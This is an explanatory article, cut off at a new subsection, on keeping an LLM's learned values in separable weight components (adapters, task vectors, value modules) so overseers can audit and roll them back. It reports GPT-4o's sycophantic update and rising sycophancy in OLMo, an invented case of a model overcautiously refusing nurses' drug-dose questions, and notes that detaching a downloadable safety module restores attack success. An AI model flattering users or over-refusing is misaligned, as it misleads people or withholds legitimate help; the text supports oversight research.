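# Keeping Learned Values in Separable Parts of a Model's Weights for Auditing and Rollback

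## What it means for a value to be separable in the weights

A large language model may tell users the truth when a flattering falsehood would please them, refuse to help with a crime, or treat both parties to a political dispute the same way. People loosely call such dispositions the model's values. Developers instill them through training, which adjusts one large collection of numbers called the model's weights. A value is separable in the weights if an identifiable part of them encodes it, so that someone could examine that part or remove it without changing the rest of the model. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. A small line of research tries to build in this separability, so far mostly for skills and bodies of knowledge and only occasionally for values.

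### How training fills the weights

A neural network passes data through layers of simple processing units, loosely called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Large models have billions of weights, also called parameters, arranged in rectangular tables called matrices. Running the model means multiplying a list of numbers by one matrix after another, with simple nonlinear steps in between.

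The adjusting works by gradient descent. Developers choose a loss, a number that measures how bad the model's output was on a given example. For text it is usually a measure of how improbable the model made the word that actually came next. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the rate at which a small nudge would raise or lower the loss. The full list of rates is the gradient, and the update rule is short:

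new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

Training changes every weight that could have reduced the loss, in proportion to how much it could have helped, whatever else that weight does. So a training example with a truthful answer about vaccines changes weights that also affect grammar, biology and tone. The loss has no term for keeping honesty in one place. Developers train networks on inputs and outputs "without regard for their internal mechanisms" (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, *Gradient Routing*, 2024). *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting alignment as "distributed across billions of parameters". This is more a premise of the paper than a measured result, though few in the field would dispute it.

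The sharing is visible even in single neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that might respond to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. The features seldom interfere with each other because most are absent from any given input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that neurons with several meanings do not by themselves prove superposition. Whatever the cause, deleting such a neuron to remove one behavior also damages others.

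Some sharing also comes from the tasks themselves. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits into short codes and rebuild the images from them. A network trained only on the digits 0 to 4 still produced codes good enough to rebuild 5 to 9, presumably because digits such as 3 and 8 have similar curves. Researchers call this entanglement, meaning that one behavior cannot change or disappear without changing others. Values such as honesty and helpfulness very likely overlap more than these digits do.

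Building the network out of parts is not enough either. Mixture-of-experts models look modular because they contain many small sub-networks, only a few of which run for any given word. In *Are Mixture-of-Experts Modular?*, Min argues that they are not modular in function, because you can't extract the experts for a single domain and use them independently.

Training happens in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a large general corpus. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimization then raises the probability of the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewards outputs that people approve of or that pass a program's check. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) lists six stages for Instella-MoE, an open 16-billion-parameter model: pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens (words or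 pieces of words), mid-training on science and reasoning, an extension to longer documents, supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning. The team released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after each stage. Each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced, and at any stage the model can pick up a value, or an existing one can change.

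### Weight deltas and adapters

Saved checkpoints make it easy to separate the weight changes made in each stage of training. Subtracting the weights of the base model (the model before that stage) from the weights after the stage gives a weight delta, and the deltas of successive stages add up exactly to the total change. Song and Zheng (2026) note in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that fine-tuning usually makes small changes that stay close to the base model, which is much of the reason that adding and comparing deltas from the same base gives sensible results. But a full delta has as many entries as the model has weights, and it mixes together everything the model learned in that stage.

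An adapter is a tidier object: a small set of added parameters that developers train while the base model stays frozen. The best-known type is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. Where the model has a weight matrix W, LoRA uses

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. A matrix of 4096 by 4096 has 16.8 million entries. A rank-16 LoRA for it has 65,536 in B and 65,536 in A, so 131,072 in all, less than one percent. Training starts with B at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first, and gradient descent then updates only A and B. For an input x the layer computes Wx + BAx. (Hu and colleagues also multiply the second term by a constant, which one can fold into B.)

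An engineer can keep the adapter in a separate file, add BA into the weights for speed, and later subtract it to get W back. Hu and colleagues wanted this to save storage, not to audit models. In one configuration of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the file for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The low rank is of limited help for auditing. It confines the adapter's contribution in each layer to at most 16 directions out of 4,096 in the example above, but an auditor can't tell from the rank what those directions mean. Sixteen directions can easily hold a habit of refusing, a tone of voice and a few facts, all learned together because they occurred together in the data.

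### What overseers want, and four tests

A value component is the part of a model's weights meant to carry one value. Overseers, whether a developer's own safety staff or outside auditors, want to inspect it to learn what it does without trying the whole model on every conceivable prompt. They also want to attribute a behavior to its source. For example, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in the open model OLMo-3-7B, the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with its user when it should not, more than doubled after the DPO stage and persisted through reinforcement learning. Finally, overseers want selective rollback, which means removing the component later without losing what the model learned after it.

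In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model fawn over users. OpenAI could not remove only part of the update from the weights, and *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* recounts that the company rolled back the whole update. It had combined candidate improvements in the use of user feedback, memory and the freshness of data. Even if each change had been stored in a separate component, OpenAI might not have been able to fix the problem by withdrawing just one. Its early assessment in *expanding on sycophancy* was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. If so, there may have been no single faulty component to withdraw.

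Whether a method gives overseers what they want comes down to four questions.

- Can an overseer detach the part? There has to be a definite operation, such as subtracting BA or ablating a module (setting it to zero or deleting it), that takes the part out.
- Does the behavior go with it? If the rest of the model produces the same behavior, the part was at most a contributor.
- Does everything else stay? That covers general ability, the other values, and anything developers trained afterwards.
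- Does the behavior stay gone? It should not return after a little further training, whether an attacker does the training or the developer does it by accident.

The middle two need measuring together, since one can abolish any behavior by wrecking the model. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) delete more and more of the weights that seem to support a behavior and plot the behavior against general ability. They call the behavior separable if it collapses while ability barely changes, and entangled if the two fall in proportion. This makes separability a matter of degree, which seems right. They also point out that weights can be necessary for a behavior without being its whole mechanism, since a model that keeps only those weights, with the rest set to zero, stops working altogether. So a value component at best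 holds a part that the value needs in order to appear, not the whole value.

The last question comes from research on unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned something. Cloud and colleagues distinguish a model that lacks the internal mechanisms for a task from one that merely performs badly on it. Most unlearning methods produce the second kind, and fine-tuning on very few examples restores the ability.

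A refusal adapter can pass the first of the four tests and fail the other three. Suppose a developer trains a LoRA on several thousand refusals of dangerous requests, then trains a second one for customer service with the first still attached. A year later, nurses complain that the model will not discuss drug doses, and the developer subtracts the refusal adapter. The subtraction is exact, so the adapter passes the first test. But the nurses still get some refusals, because the base model had already learned to refuse some requests in earlier training. The customer-service answers also become strange, because gradient descent fitted the second adapter to a model that contained the first, and removing BA from one layer changes the input to every layer after it. A change in what one component does because another is present is called interference. Then the next routine fine-tuning run happens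 to include a few dozen polite refusals, and the model goes back to refusing as much as it did before the subtraction.

The example is invented, but nothing in it is unusual. An adapter passes the first test by construction, so passing it is no evidence about whether the adapter would pass the other three.

### Why a value is harder to delimit than a task

Translation from English to French has recognizable inputs and outputs and a test set. An overseer who detaches a translation adapter can score the model before and after and be fairly confident that the test checked the right thing. Honesty is harder to isolate because it affects medical advice, contract summaries and whether a coding agent admits that it skipped the tests, and few of the prompts in these cases are about honesty.

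Studies get around this by using one test set as a proxy for the value. *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) uses half of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, to train honesty and the other half to score it. It measures helpfulness as the percentage of comparisons a model wins on another question set. These measures are reasonable for comparing training methods, but they are weak evidence about a value component, because a component could account for everything TruthfulQA measures without affecting the coding agent.

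A value also depends on context that labels on single texts miss. The same reply can be safe after one prompt and harmful after another, and harm is probably among the easier values to label. Chen and colleagues encountered this problem when they built a separate value module to steer a frozen model away from harmful output. They first trained the module to recognize harmful text in isolation, then trained it on replies paired with their prompts. The second step improved detection for most of the models they tried, most clearly on a dataset with many context-dependent cases.

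Behaviors also spread beyond the context in which developers trained them. When OpenAI trained a "Nerdy" personality that it offered users, it unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. OpenAI's *where the goblins came from* reports that mentions of goblins then rose by nearly the same proportion in answers that did not use the Nerdy personality as in those that did. A word search can measure the spread of a verbal tic like this one, but not a change in a value, such as a slight loss of candor.

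### The case for building the separation in

If ordinary training mixes everything together, an overseer can try to untangle the result afterwards or intervene during training. Cloud and colleagues argue for intervening during training. Understanding a whole network is a huge undertaking, and they think it is unnecessary because controlling the mechanisms behind a few safety-critical properties, such as hazardous knowledge or the capacity for deception, might be enough for significant guarantees. Their method, gradient routing, uses the type of each training example to determine which parameters that example may update. The wider program is called selective modularity, "selective" because it imposes structure only for the chosen properties and leaves the rest to gradient descent.

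Proponents of separable values expect interpretability researchers to have a smaller area to search, and they expect deleting a region to remove what it carries. They also see separability as offering an alternative to penalizing detected bad behavior in training. If the behavior scores well on the training objective and can become harder to detect through small changes, a penalty pushes the model toward misbehavior that nobody detects. Developers can avoid that pressure by sending the detected cases to a known region and deleting that region after training, but they have less control over how the model behaves until then.

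Another advantage of removal is that one can test it before release by trying hard to restore the behavior with fine-tuning. But fine-tuning might teach the behavior afresh instead of uncovering a remnant, in which case the test is too strict and rejects models from which the behavior had been removed.

Proponents acknowledge that the program may fail. Supervising a network's internals is cruder than training on its behavior. The structure that would make a model safer may limit its ability to fit the data too much, and the properties that can be induced may not help. Someone also has to decide which training examples go to which part of the weights, and this is harder for values. A paper on virology is easy to recognize, but whether a sentence is honest depends partly on what the model that produced it believes. Proponents are also unsure how to distinguish a disposition from a capability,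 and whether the distinction is useful for developing these methods.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters with deletable modules for knowledge of sensitive subjects such as virology, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied it to production models. How to instruction-tune a model built this way is still an open question. This is a serious gap for work on values, because developers do much of their deliberate shaping of a model's values after pretraining.

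## Detaching an adapter to undo a behavior

The simplest way to try to keep one value separate after pretraining is to train it into an adapter while the base model stays frozen. At run time, the software loads the adapter alongside the base model, and each adapted layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. To undo the behavior, the engineer unloads the adapter, and those layers go back to computing Wx.

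Unloading the adapter restores the base model exactly because training never changed the base weights W. With the same hardware and settings, the model gives every possible next word the same probability as it did before the adapter existed. An overseer can therefore undo the adapter's effects completely, however long it trained and even if no interpretability method has explained what it learned.

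Engineers often give up the ability to detach an adapter when they merge it into the base weights for speed, replacing W with W + BA. If they keep a copy of W, they lose nothing. One unlearning system in *MLUBench* (2026) works this way, merging an adapter into a separate model when a prompt calls for it and sending other prompts to the untouched base. If the engineers keep only the sum and the adapter, subtracting BA nearly recovers W, but rounding can leave small errors. With three significant digits, 0.234 + 1.00 rounds to 1.23, and subtracting 1.00 leaves 0.23 instead of 0.234. If they keep only the sum, they can't recover W, because different bases and adapters can add up to the same weights. A merged weight of 3 could be a base of 1 plus an adapter of 2, or a base of 2 plus an adapter of 1.

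An auditor who wants to re-attach an archived adapter to see what it did also has to use the base model it was trained on. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) describes a public LoRA that was listed for Llama-3.1 but trained on Llama-3. On the wrong base, it changed the model's behavior in visible but meaningless ways. Two of four candidate adapters for one version of Mistral-7B also failed the check for a matching base. An auditor who skipped this check could write a detailed but entirely wrong account of such an adapter.

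### Measuring how much comes back

Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, proposes a score for rollback called the recoverability factor:

RF = 1 − KL(original, recovered) / KL(original, adapted)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a single prompt, take each possible next word and multiply the original model's probability for it by the logarithm of the ratio between that probability and the other model's. Adding up the results gives the divergence, which is zero if the two models agree completely. Konduru averages it over a fixed set of prompts. If an adapter moves the model to a divergence of 2.0 and rollback brings that down to 0.5, RF is 1 − 0.5/2.0, or 0.75. A full return scores 1 and a rollback that achieves nothing scores 0. (Konduru gives the range as 0 to 1, but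 a botched rollback that took the model further from the original would score below zero.)

The experiments used two open Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Unloading an adapter scored 1 and left a divergence below one millionth, while changing the shared weights directly scored 0. The mildest direct change left a divergence of 0.169 in the smaller model and 0.355 in the larger, and the strongest left about 15 in both.

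Neither score is surprising. Konduru proves the 1 in a couple of lines (identical weights give identical probabilities, so the divergence is zero) and describes recovery as exact by construction. The 0 is nearly as predictable, because the comparison models had no saved copy of the original weights and the reset restored nothing. Konduru also lists recoverability of 30, 40 and 10 percent for weight changes at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, which contradicts the zeros. Whichever figures are right, the comparison leaves out the obvious alternative of loading a checkpoint saved before the training, which restores the weights exactly and so also scores 1. Konduru accepts this, and claims irreversibility only where nobody kept a copy.

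An adapter has practical advantages over a checkpoint. The file can be thousands of times smaller, and a server can attach it for one user and not for the next. But an adapter is no better than a checkpoint for restoring the original model. It might add selective rollback, but Konduru did not test several behaviors attached at once, so the results don't show whether it does.

### Selective rollback in a model with one weight

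A model with a single weight, w, is enough to show the difficulty. In the base model, w is 1. The first stage of training adds 2, bringing w to 3. The second stage minimizes the loss (w − 4)², so it only has to add 1 to reach 4. The engineer stores the two changes, +2 and +1, in separate files.

The engineer later decides that stage one was a mistake and removes it, which leaves the weight at 1 + 1 = 2. If stage two had trained on the base alone, it would have added 3 and reached 4. The subtraction was exact and stage two's file is intact, but the weight has moved only a third of the way from its base value to stage two's target.

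The problem arises because the gradient, 2(w − 4), depends on the whole weight w, including whatever stage one added. Training stops when the total is right, so stage two's file holds only the gap that stage one left. Removing stage one can even leave the weight further from 4 than the base was. If stage one had added 5 and overshot to 6, stage two would have learned −2, and removing stage one would leave −1. In training for values, later stages probably offset earlier ones fairly often, because developers add them to make corrections. For example, if one adapter makes a model refuse too much and a later one reduces the refusals, removing the first leaves the second still reducing them, and the model may then refuse too little.

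Checkpoints don't help here. The engineer would have saved the weight at 1, 3 and 4. Only 4 matches what stage two would have produced without stage one, and only because the model is so simple. In a real network, the checkpoint after stage two would still contain whatever else stage one had taught.

The engineer could instead train each stage separately on the base. The files would then hold +2 and +3, and removing either would leave exactly what the other produces alone. But with both attached the weight is 6, when the target for stage two was 4. Training in sequence gives the right combined weight but can leave the wrong one after a removal. With only one weight, neither method gets both right. A model with billions of weights may avoid this problem, since two stages that depend on different weights needn't disturb each other, and both methods then give the same result. How closely real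 learned values approach this separation is an empirical question, and it applies to task vectors as much as to adapters.

Training in sequence is the natural choice for anyone who issues adapters over time. *Elytra* (2025), which concerns adapters that protect vision models against adversarial images, trains each new adapter to minimize the loss of the base model combined with all the earlier adapters and the new one. The paper doesn't consider sequential training a significant drawback, because security fixes come out one after another anyway. This is reasonable as long as nobody wants to withdraw an adapter. Removing the second of five would leave three later adapters that were trained while it was attached.

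The same dependence shows up when a developer updates the base model, because adapters already in service may no longer fit it. *ReLoRA* (2026) repairs these adapters using both the old adapter and the change in the base, since copying the old adapter across can miss how the update and the adapter interact. An archive of value adapters would need this kind of maintenance with every new base model.

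Konduru's score can't measure selective rollback as it stands, because it uses the original model as its reference. The right reference is the model that would have resulted from skipping stage one. Researchers have to train that model to make the comparison, and anyone who already has it doesn't need the rollback. The extra training is acceptable for research, but it may be one reason such tests are hard to find.

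### Value modules outside the base

Several recent systems go further than an ordinary LoRA and put the value in a module of its own, beside a base that keeps its weights. At Apple, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, built small networks that read the base's internal states without altering them. The base and the safety module each produce logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next word, and the system mixes them:

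output = softmax(λ × base logits + (1 − λ) × module logits)

Softmax converts scores into probabilities. An operator can adjust λ after training. At λ = 1, the output comes from the base model alone, and lower values give the module more influence. An ordinary LoRA changes the internal states throughout the network, so getting the same control with a LoRA requires running both the original and the adapted model.

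Krishna and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B, a chat model without explicit safety training, and trained the modules on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured safety with StrongREJECT, which scores how much specific and convincing help a model gives with forbidden requests, and general ability with MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following. An ordinary LoRA cut the StrongREJECT score by 93 percent and kept 90 percent of the base's MT-Bench score. A module made from copies of the base's last two layers cut the StrongREJECT score by 86 percent and kept 92 percent of the MT-Bench score. A much smaller module, at its best setting, cut the StrongREJECT score by only 45 percent and kept 91 percent of the MT-Bench score. When a second module, a classifier, switched the small module on only for prompts that looked unsafe, the cut rose to 93 percent and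 the MT-Bench score stayed at 98 percent of the base's. Part of that gain may be an artifact, because StrongREJECT also gives low scores to useless answers, and the small module wrote badly when its output outweighed the base's.

Chen and colleagues' Stable Value Guidance Transformer (SVGT) intervenes at a different point. Its value module, which first learned to recognize harmful text and then to judge replies in context, reads the base model's internal state at a middle-to-late layer and scores how harmful the text is becoming. The gradient of that score gives the direction that would make the state safer. The module turns this direction into five to ten artificial tokens, inserts them between the prompt and the answer, and refreshes them every few words as the base model writes. The base model attends to these tokens as it does to the words in the prompt.

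With Llama-3.2-3B as the base, SVGT lowered the success rate of adversarial requests on the HarmBench test from 67 to 18.5 percent, compared with 25.5 percent for a LoRA trained with DPO. Chen and colleagues also had outside judges, including GPT-4, rate a sample of the answers. Their ratings agreed closely with the main result, so the gain doesn't seem to come from using the module to score its own output. With SVGT, the model scored two points lower on MMLU (general knowledge) and three lower on GSM8K (school mathematics), and took 52 to 65 percent longer per answer.

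*VISA* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) separates values from knowledge at the level of text. A frozen base model writes an answer. A second model estimates how strongly the answer expresses each of ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security and benevolence, and a third computes how far an instruction like "make this more conservation-oriented" should shift them. Another model, trained with one reward for hitting the target values and another for keeping the facts, then rewrites the answer. This rewriter, built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, scored 0.873 for consistency with the original answer, against 0.841 for the best of several prompted commercial models. Training raised Qwen3-4B's match to the target values only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.71. Gemini-3-Pro matched the values better, at about 0.75, but its consistency was no higher than 0.61.

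All three teams measured performance, but none tested removal in a demanding way. Krishna and colleagues did turn their dial all the way to the base, but their formula guarantees the result at that setting. No team trained anything further with a module in place and then removed it, so the one-weight problem never arose. Zephyr's lack of explicit safety training also helped, because detaching a module does not remove refusals learned in the base.

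In one VISA experiment, fine-tuning on mathematics shifted a model's values, even though the training data were not about values. The experiment then used the rewriter to search for training data that would cause less drift, and in an 8-billion-parameter model the drift fell by 43 percent with almost no loss in mathematics. But the fine-tuning changed the base model itself instead of keeping the changes separate, so unloading the rewriter would not undo them. The developers would need a checkpoint from before the fine-tuning.

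Exact removal is also awkward when the removable part keeps the model safe. Anyone who has the files for SVGT can run the base model without the module, and attacks then succeed 67 percent of the time again. A developer that serves the model from its own machines can control this. If the weights are downloadable, anyone who downloads them can detach the refusal module just as an overseer can.

### Deleting one user's data

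Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026) did check removal, but of personal data rather than values. Their *Separable Expert Architecture* keeps everything a model learns about a user in one folder of 2 to 5 megabytes. The folder holds a small LoRA, vectors that adjust the style of the answers, and a set of preferences among four shared adapters for subjects such as code and security. Training never sends a user's data into the base model or the shared adapters. To make the model forget the user, an operator deletes the folder.

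To verify this, Schneider and colleagues generated answers without the folder and compared their word frequencies with those of a stored baseline from the unpersonalized model. The mean KL divergence was about 0.21 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and 82 percent of checks passed for Phi-3.5-mini and 89 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. These pass rates are lower than Konduru's perfect score because the measurements differ. Konduru compared the models' full probabilities, while Schneider and colleagues compared samples of text, and two samples from the same model differ by about 0.15 nats through chance alone. They set the passing threshold at twice that noise level. With a threshold equal to the noise level, only 24 percent of checks would have passed for Phi and 17 percent for Llama. At three times the noise level, 97 and 99 percent would have passed.

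Schneider and colleagues attribute the failed checks to sampling noise, which is almost certainly right, since both sides of the comparison ran the same weights. But that noise also makes the check weak. It could catch a gross error, such as software that kept loading the folder, but would probably miss a faint trace of a user. Schneider and colleagues call it a sanity check and base the guarantee on the system's design. Comparing probabilities before sampling would be far more sensitive and take little extra work.

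The guarantee is sound because nothing else trains with a user's folder attached. In the one-weight model, this means no later stage builds on a user's change. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that their four invented users were easy to keep apart because they had different interests. As a next step, they propose updating the shared adapters from users' conversations, with added noise to limit how much any one person can influence the result. Deleting a folder would then leave a trace of that person in the shared adapters, though a small one if the noise worked as intended. Personal adapters, like any others, are tied to their base model, so a new base model means generating them all again.

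### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, finished on Friday, and by Sunday had concluded that the model's behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours.

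OpenAI went back to an earlier checkpoint. For the quick fix, it edited the system prompt, which is separate from the weights and which engineers can change in minutes.

On April 29, OpenAI attributed the problem to putting too much weight on short-term feedback. On May 2, it explained in more detail how changes that looked good individually could cause problems when combined. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reinforcement learning. OpenAI believed that the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It suspected the ratings in particular, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers. It had also seen the memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

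OpenAI tested many small adjustments independently, combined them into one model and evaluated that model before launch. The combined model did well on the standard evaluations, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation aimed at sycophancy and launched the model anyway. Keeping the adjustments in separate adapters would not have fixed this, because someone would still have had to think of testing them together for sycophancy.

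It isn't clear that OpenAI could have trained a separate adapter for each change. In reinforcement learning of this kind, the various rewards are combined into one score for each answer, and the weights are updated according to that total, so no part of the weight change comes from the thumbs-up data alone. An adapter holding the whole update would have let OpenAI roll it back, as it did with the checkpoint, perhaps faster. To remove the effect of the ratings and keep everything else, OpenAI would have had to run the training again without them.

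## Subtracting a behavior with task arithmetic

Unloading an adapter undoes only what the adapter added. If a model learned to insult people during pretraining, there is no adapter to unload, but task arithmetic can be used to remove the behavior. An engineer trains a copy of the model to insult people more, calculates how the weights changed, and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

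Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the method. Its basic object is the task vector, the weight delta from fine-tuning on one task:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

Here θ_pre is the base model's weights written out as one long list, and θ_ft is the same list after fine-tuning. An engineer can stretch, add or subtract such lists entry by entry, which gives three operations:

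- Scaling: θ_new = θ_pre + λτ
- Addition: θ_new = θ_pre + λ(τ₁ + τ₂)
- Negation: θ_new = θ_pre − λτ

In the scaling formula, λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Negation starts at the base model and moves along the same line in the opposite direction. Suppose fine-tuning on insults took one weight from 1.0 to 1.3. The task vector's entry for that weight is 0.3, and negation with λ = 0.5 sets the weight to 0.85, a value that no training run produced. Subtracting an adapter from the model it was trained on restores weights that someone has already used. Because negation produces new weights instead, the only way to find out whether the model still works is to test it.

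### The original experiments

To make GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI language model, less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues first fine-tuned a copy of it on online comments from the Civil Comments dataset with toxicity scores above 0.8. They then took the weight delta, the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, and subtracted a scaled copy of it from the original model, choosing the scale on held-out data. They used a classifier called Detoxify to score a thousand outputs from each model. As a control, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model's prediction is split between at each step, so lower is better.

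| GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Gradient ascent is ordinary training with the sign of the update flipped, so each step makes the toxic comments less probable. The loss has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it even as the model's other abilities degrade, and here they were badly damaged. The random vector changed nothing, so negation worked because of the direction of the weight change, not just its size.

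Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments is the more interesting alternative to negation because most developers would try it first. It did slightly worse than negation on both measures. Out of a thousand outputs per model, 18 were toxic after fine-tuning and 8 after negation, which is about the largest difference that could still be due to chance.

The image experiments gave similar results. They used CLIP models, which classify a picture by matching it to text descriptions, and eight tasks such as reading traffic signs and identifying land use from satellite photographs. In the largest model, ViT-L/14, negation cut accuracy on the target task from 64.8 to 19.0 percent on average. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of object recognition that served as the control, fell from 75.5 to 72.9 percent. A random vector of matching size also lowered ImageNet accuracy to 72.9 percent, but it lowered accuracy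 on the target tasks only to 60.9 percent. The small drop on ImageNet was therefore about what any change of that size to the weights would have caused. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy to 3.9 percent on the target tasks and 16.3 percent on ImageNet.

### Lowering a behavior and containing it

The experiments show that moving the weights along a certain direction reduces a behavior. An overseer who wants a value component also needs to know that the direction contains that behavior and nothing else. Gradient ascent, for example, found a direction that reduced toxicity to zero, but moving the weights along it also removed most of what GPT-2 could do.

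The toxic task vector probably encodes more than toxicity. The copy of the model trained on Civil Comments learned to write abuse, but it must also have learned to write short, informal, argumentative posts. Subtracting the vector moves the model away from both the abuse and the style. Some of the drop in toxicity could therefore come from the model sounding less like an internet comment section, and perplexity on Wikipedia articles would hardly reflect this change.

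The choice of scale complicates the evidence further. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) choose the scale that gives the lowest target accuracy while keeping 95 percent of the accuracy on the control. This is a sensible way to use the method, but because the scale is chosen to limit the loss on the control, a small loss there isn't evidence that the edit was precise. Showing that requires tests that played no part in choosing the scale.

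Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, show how much the choice of control matters. For comparison with their own method, they ran ordinary weight negation at full strength on CLIP-type models, with two controls. Accuracy fell by 30.1 points on the target task, about 1.5 points on ImageNet, and 13.4 points on CIFAR-100, another general object-recognition test. If ImageNet had been the only control, as it was in the original image experiments, the side effects would have seemed minor.

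### When subtraction should stay local

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues worked out what has to be true of a model for task arithmetic to work without side effects. They call the condition weight disentanglement. For two tasks, with scales α₁ and α₂ (negative for a subtraction), it requires that

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + g₂(x; α₂τ₂) + g₀(x)

where f is the model's output for an input x and θ₀ is the base weights. The function g₁ must be zero for every input that doesn't belong to task 1, g₂ must be zero for every input that doesn't belong to task 2, and g₀ must be zero for inputs that belong to either. In other words, on a task 1 input the model acts as if only τ₁ had been applied, and on an input from neither task it acts like the base. The condition guarantees that an edit stays local. It doesn't guarantee that the edit does its job, since a model could satisfy it and still perform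 the target task perfectly well after the subtraction.

One can measure how much two task vectors interfere by counting how often the model's predictions on each task's inputs change when both vectors are applied instead of that task's vector alone. For a small CLIP model, the count was low near the base weights and rose once the vectors were scaled by more than 1.

A toy calculation shows why distance matters. Suppose the output is (1 + a)(1 + b), where one task vector sets a and the other sets b. This expands to 1 + a + b + ab. The ab term appears only when both changes are present, so it is interference. It is a tenth the size of either change when a and b are both 0.1, but as large as either change when both are 1.

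Linearized fine-tuning gets rid of the ab term by construction. It replaces the network with its straight-line approximation around the base weights,

f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

where ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The effects of two vectors now simply add up. Each vector's effect still has to vanish on the other task's inputs, and linearity alone doesn't ensure that. In the case Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues illustrate, a model linearized and trained on satellite images, the components it relied on were far more active on satellite images than on pictures of cars.

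Linearized fine-tuning made negation much more effective. In the smallest CLIP model, negation left 24.0 percent accuracy on the target task with ordinary fine-tuning and 10.9 percent with linearized fine-tuning, while control accuracy was about 61 percent both times. In ViT-L/14, the corresponding target accuracies were 18.0 and 7.9 percent. However, the edited model is the linearized one, which takes somewhat more compute to run and is usually a little worse at any single task. Linearity also doesn't explain why ordinary task arithmetic works, since these models don't stay in the linear range when fine-tuned normally. The disentanglement seems to come from pretraining, because when Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned networks with random starting weights and added up the task vectors, accuracy was no better than guessing.

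Later theory has mostly built on this condition. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, arrive at the same condition for very wide transformers, the networks used in language models. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) argues that the condition describes the ideal outcome without explaining its cause. It proves that a deeper property guarantees disentanglement and also makes certain weight vectors orthogonal (at right angles to each other). Because that property is too abstract to train for, the paper's method instead penalizes departures from orthogonality during fine-tuning, which improved several kinds of task arithmetic.

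The definition assumes that tasks have separate inputs, and better training won't make that true of values. The assumption is reasonable for cars and handwritten digits, because no picture belongs to both. But honesty has no inputs of its own, and a prompt that tests it may also call for tact or a refusal. The definition would then require the honesty vector to change nothing on prompts assigned to tact or refusal, even where the model's honesty ought to change. A definition that suits values would have to refer to aspects of an answer instead of sets of prompts, and those aspects are much harder to define, let alone measure.

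#### Related, unrelated and opposed tasks

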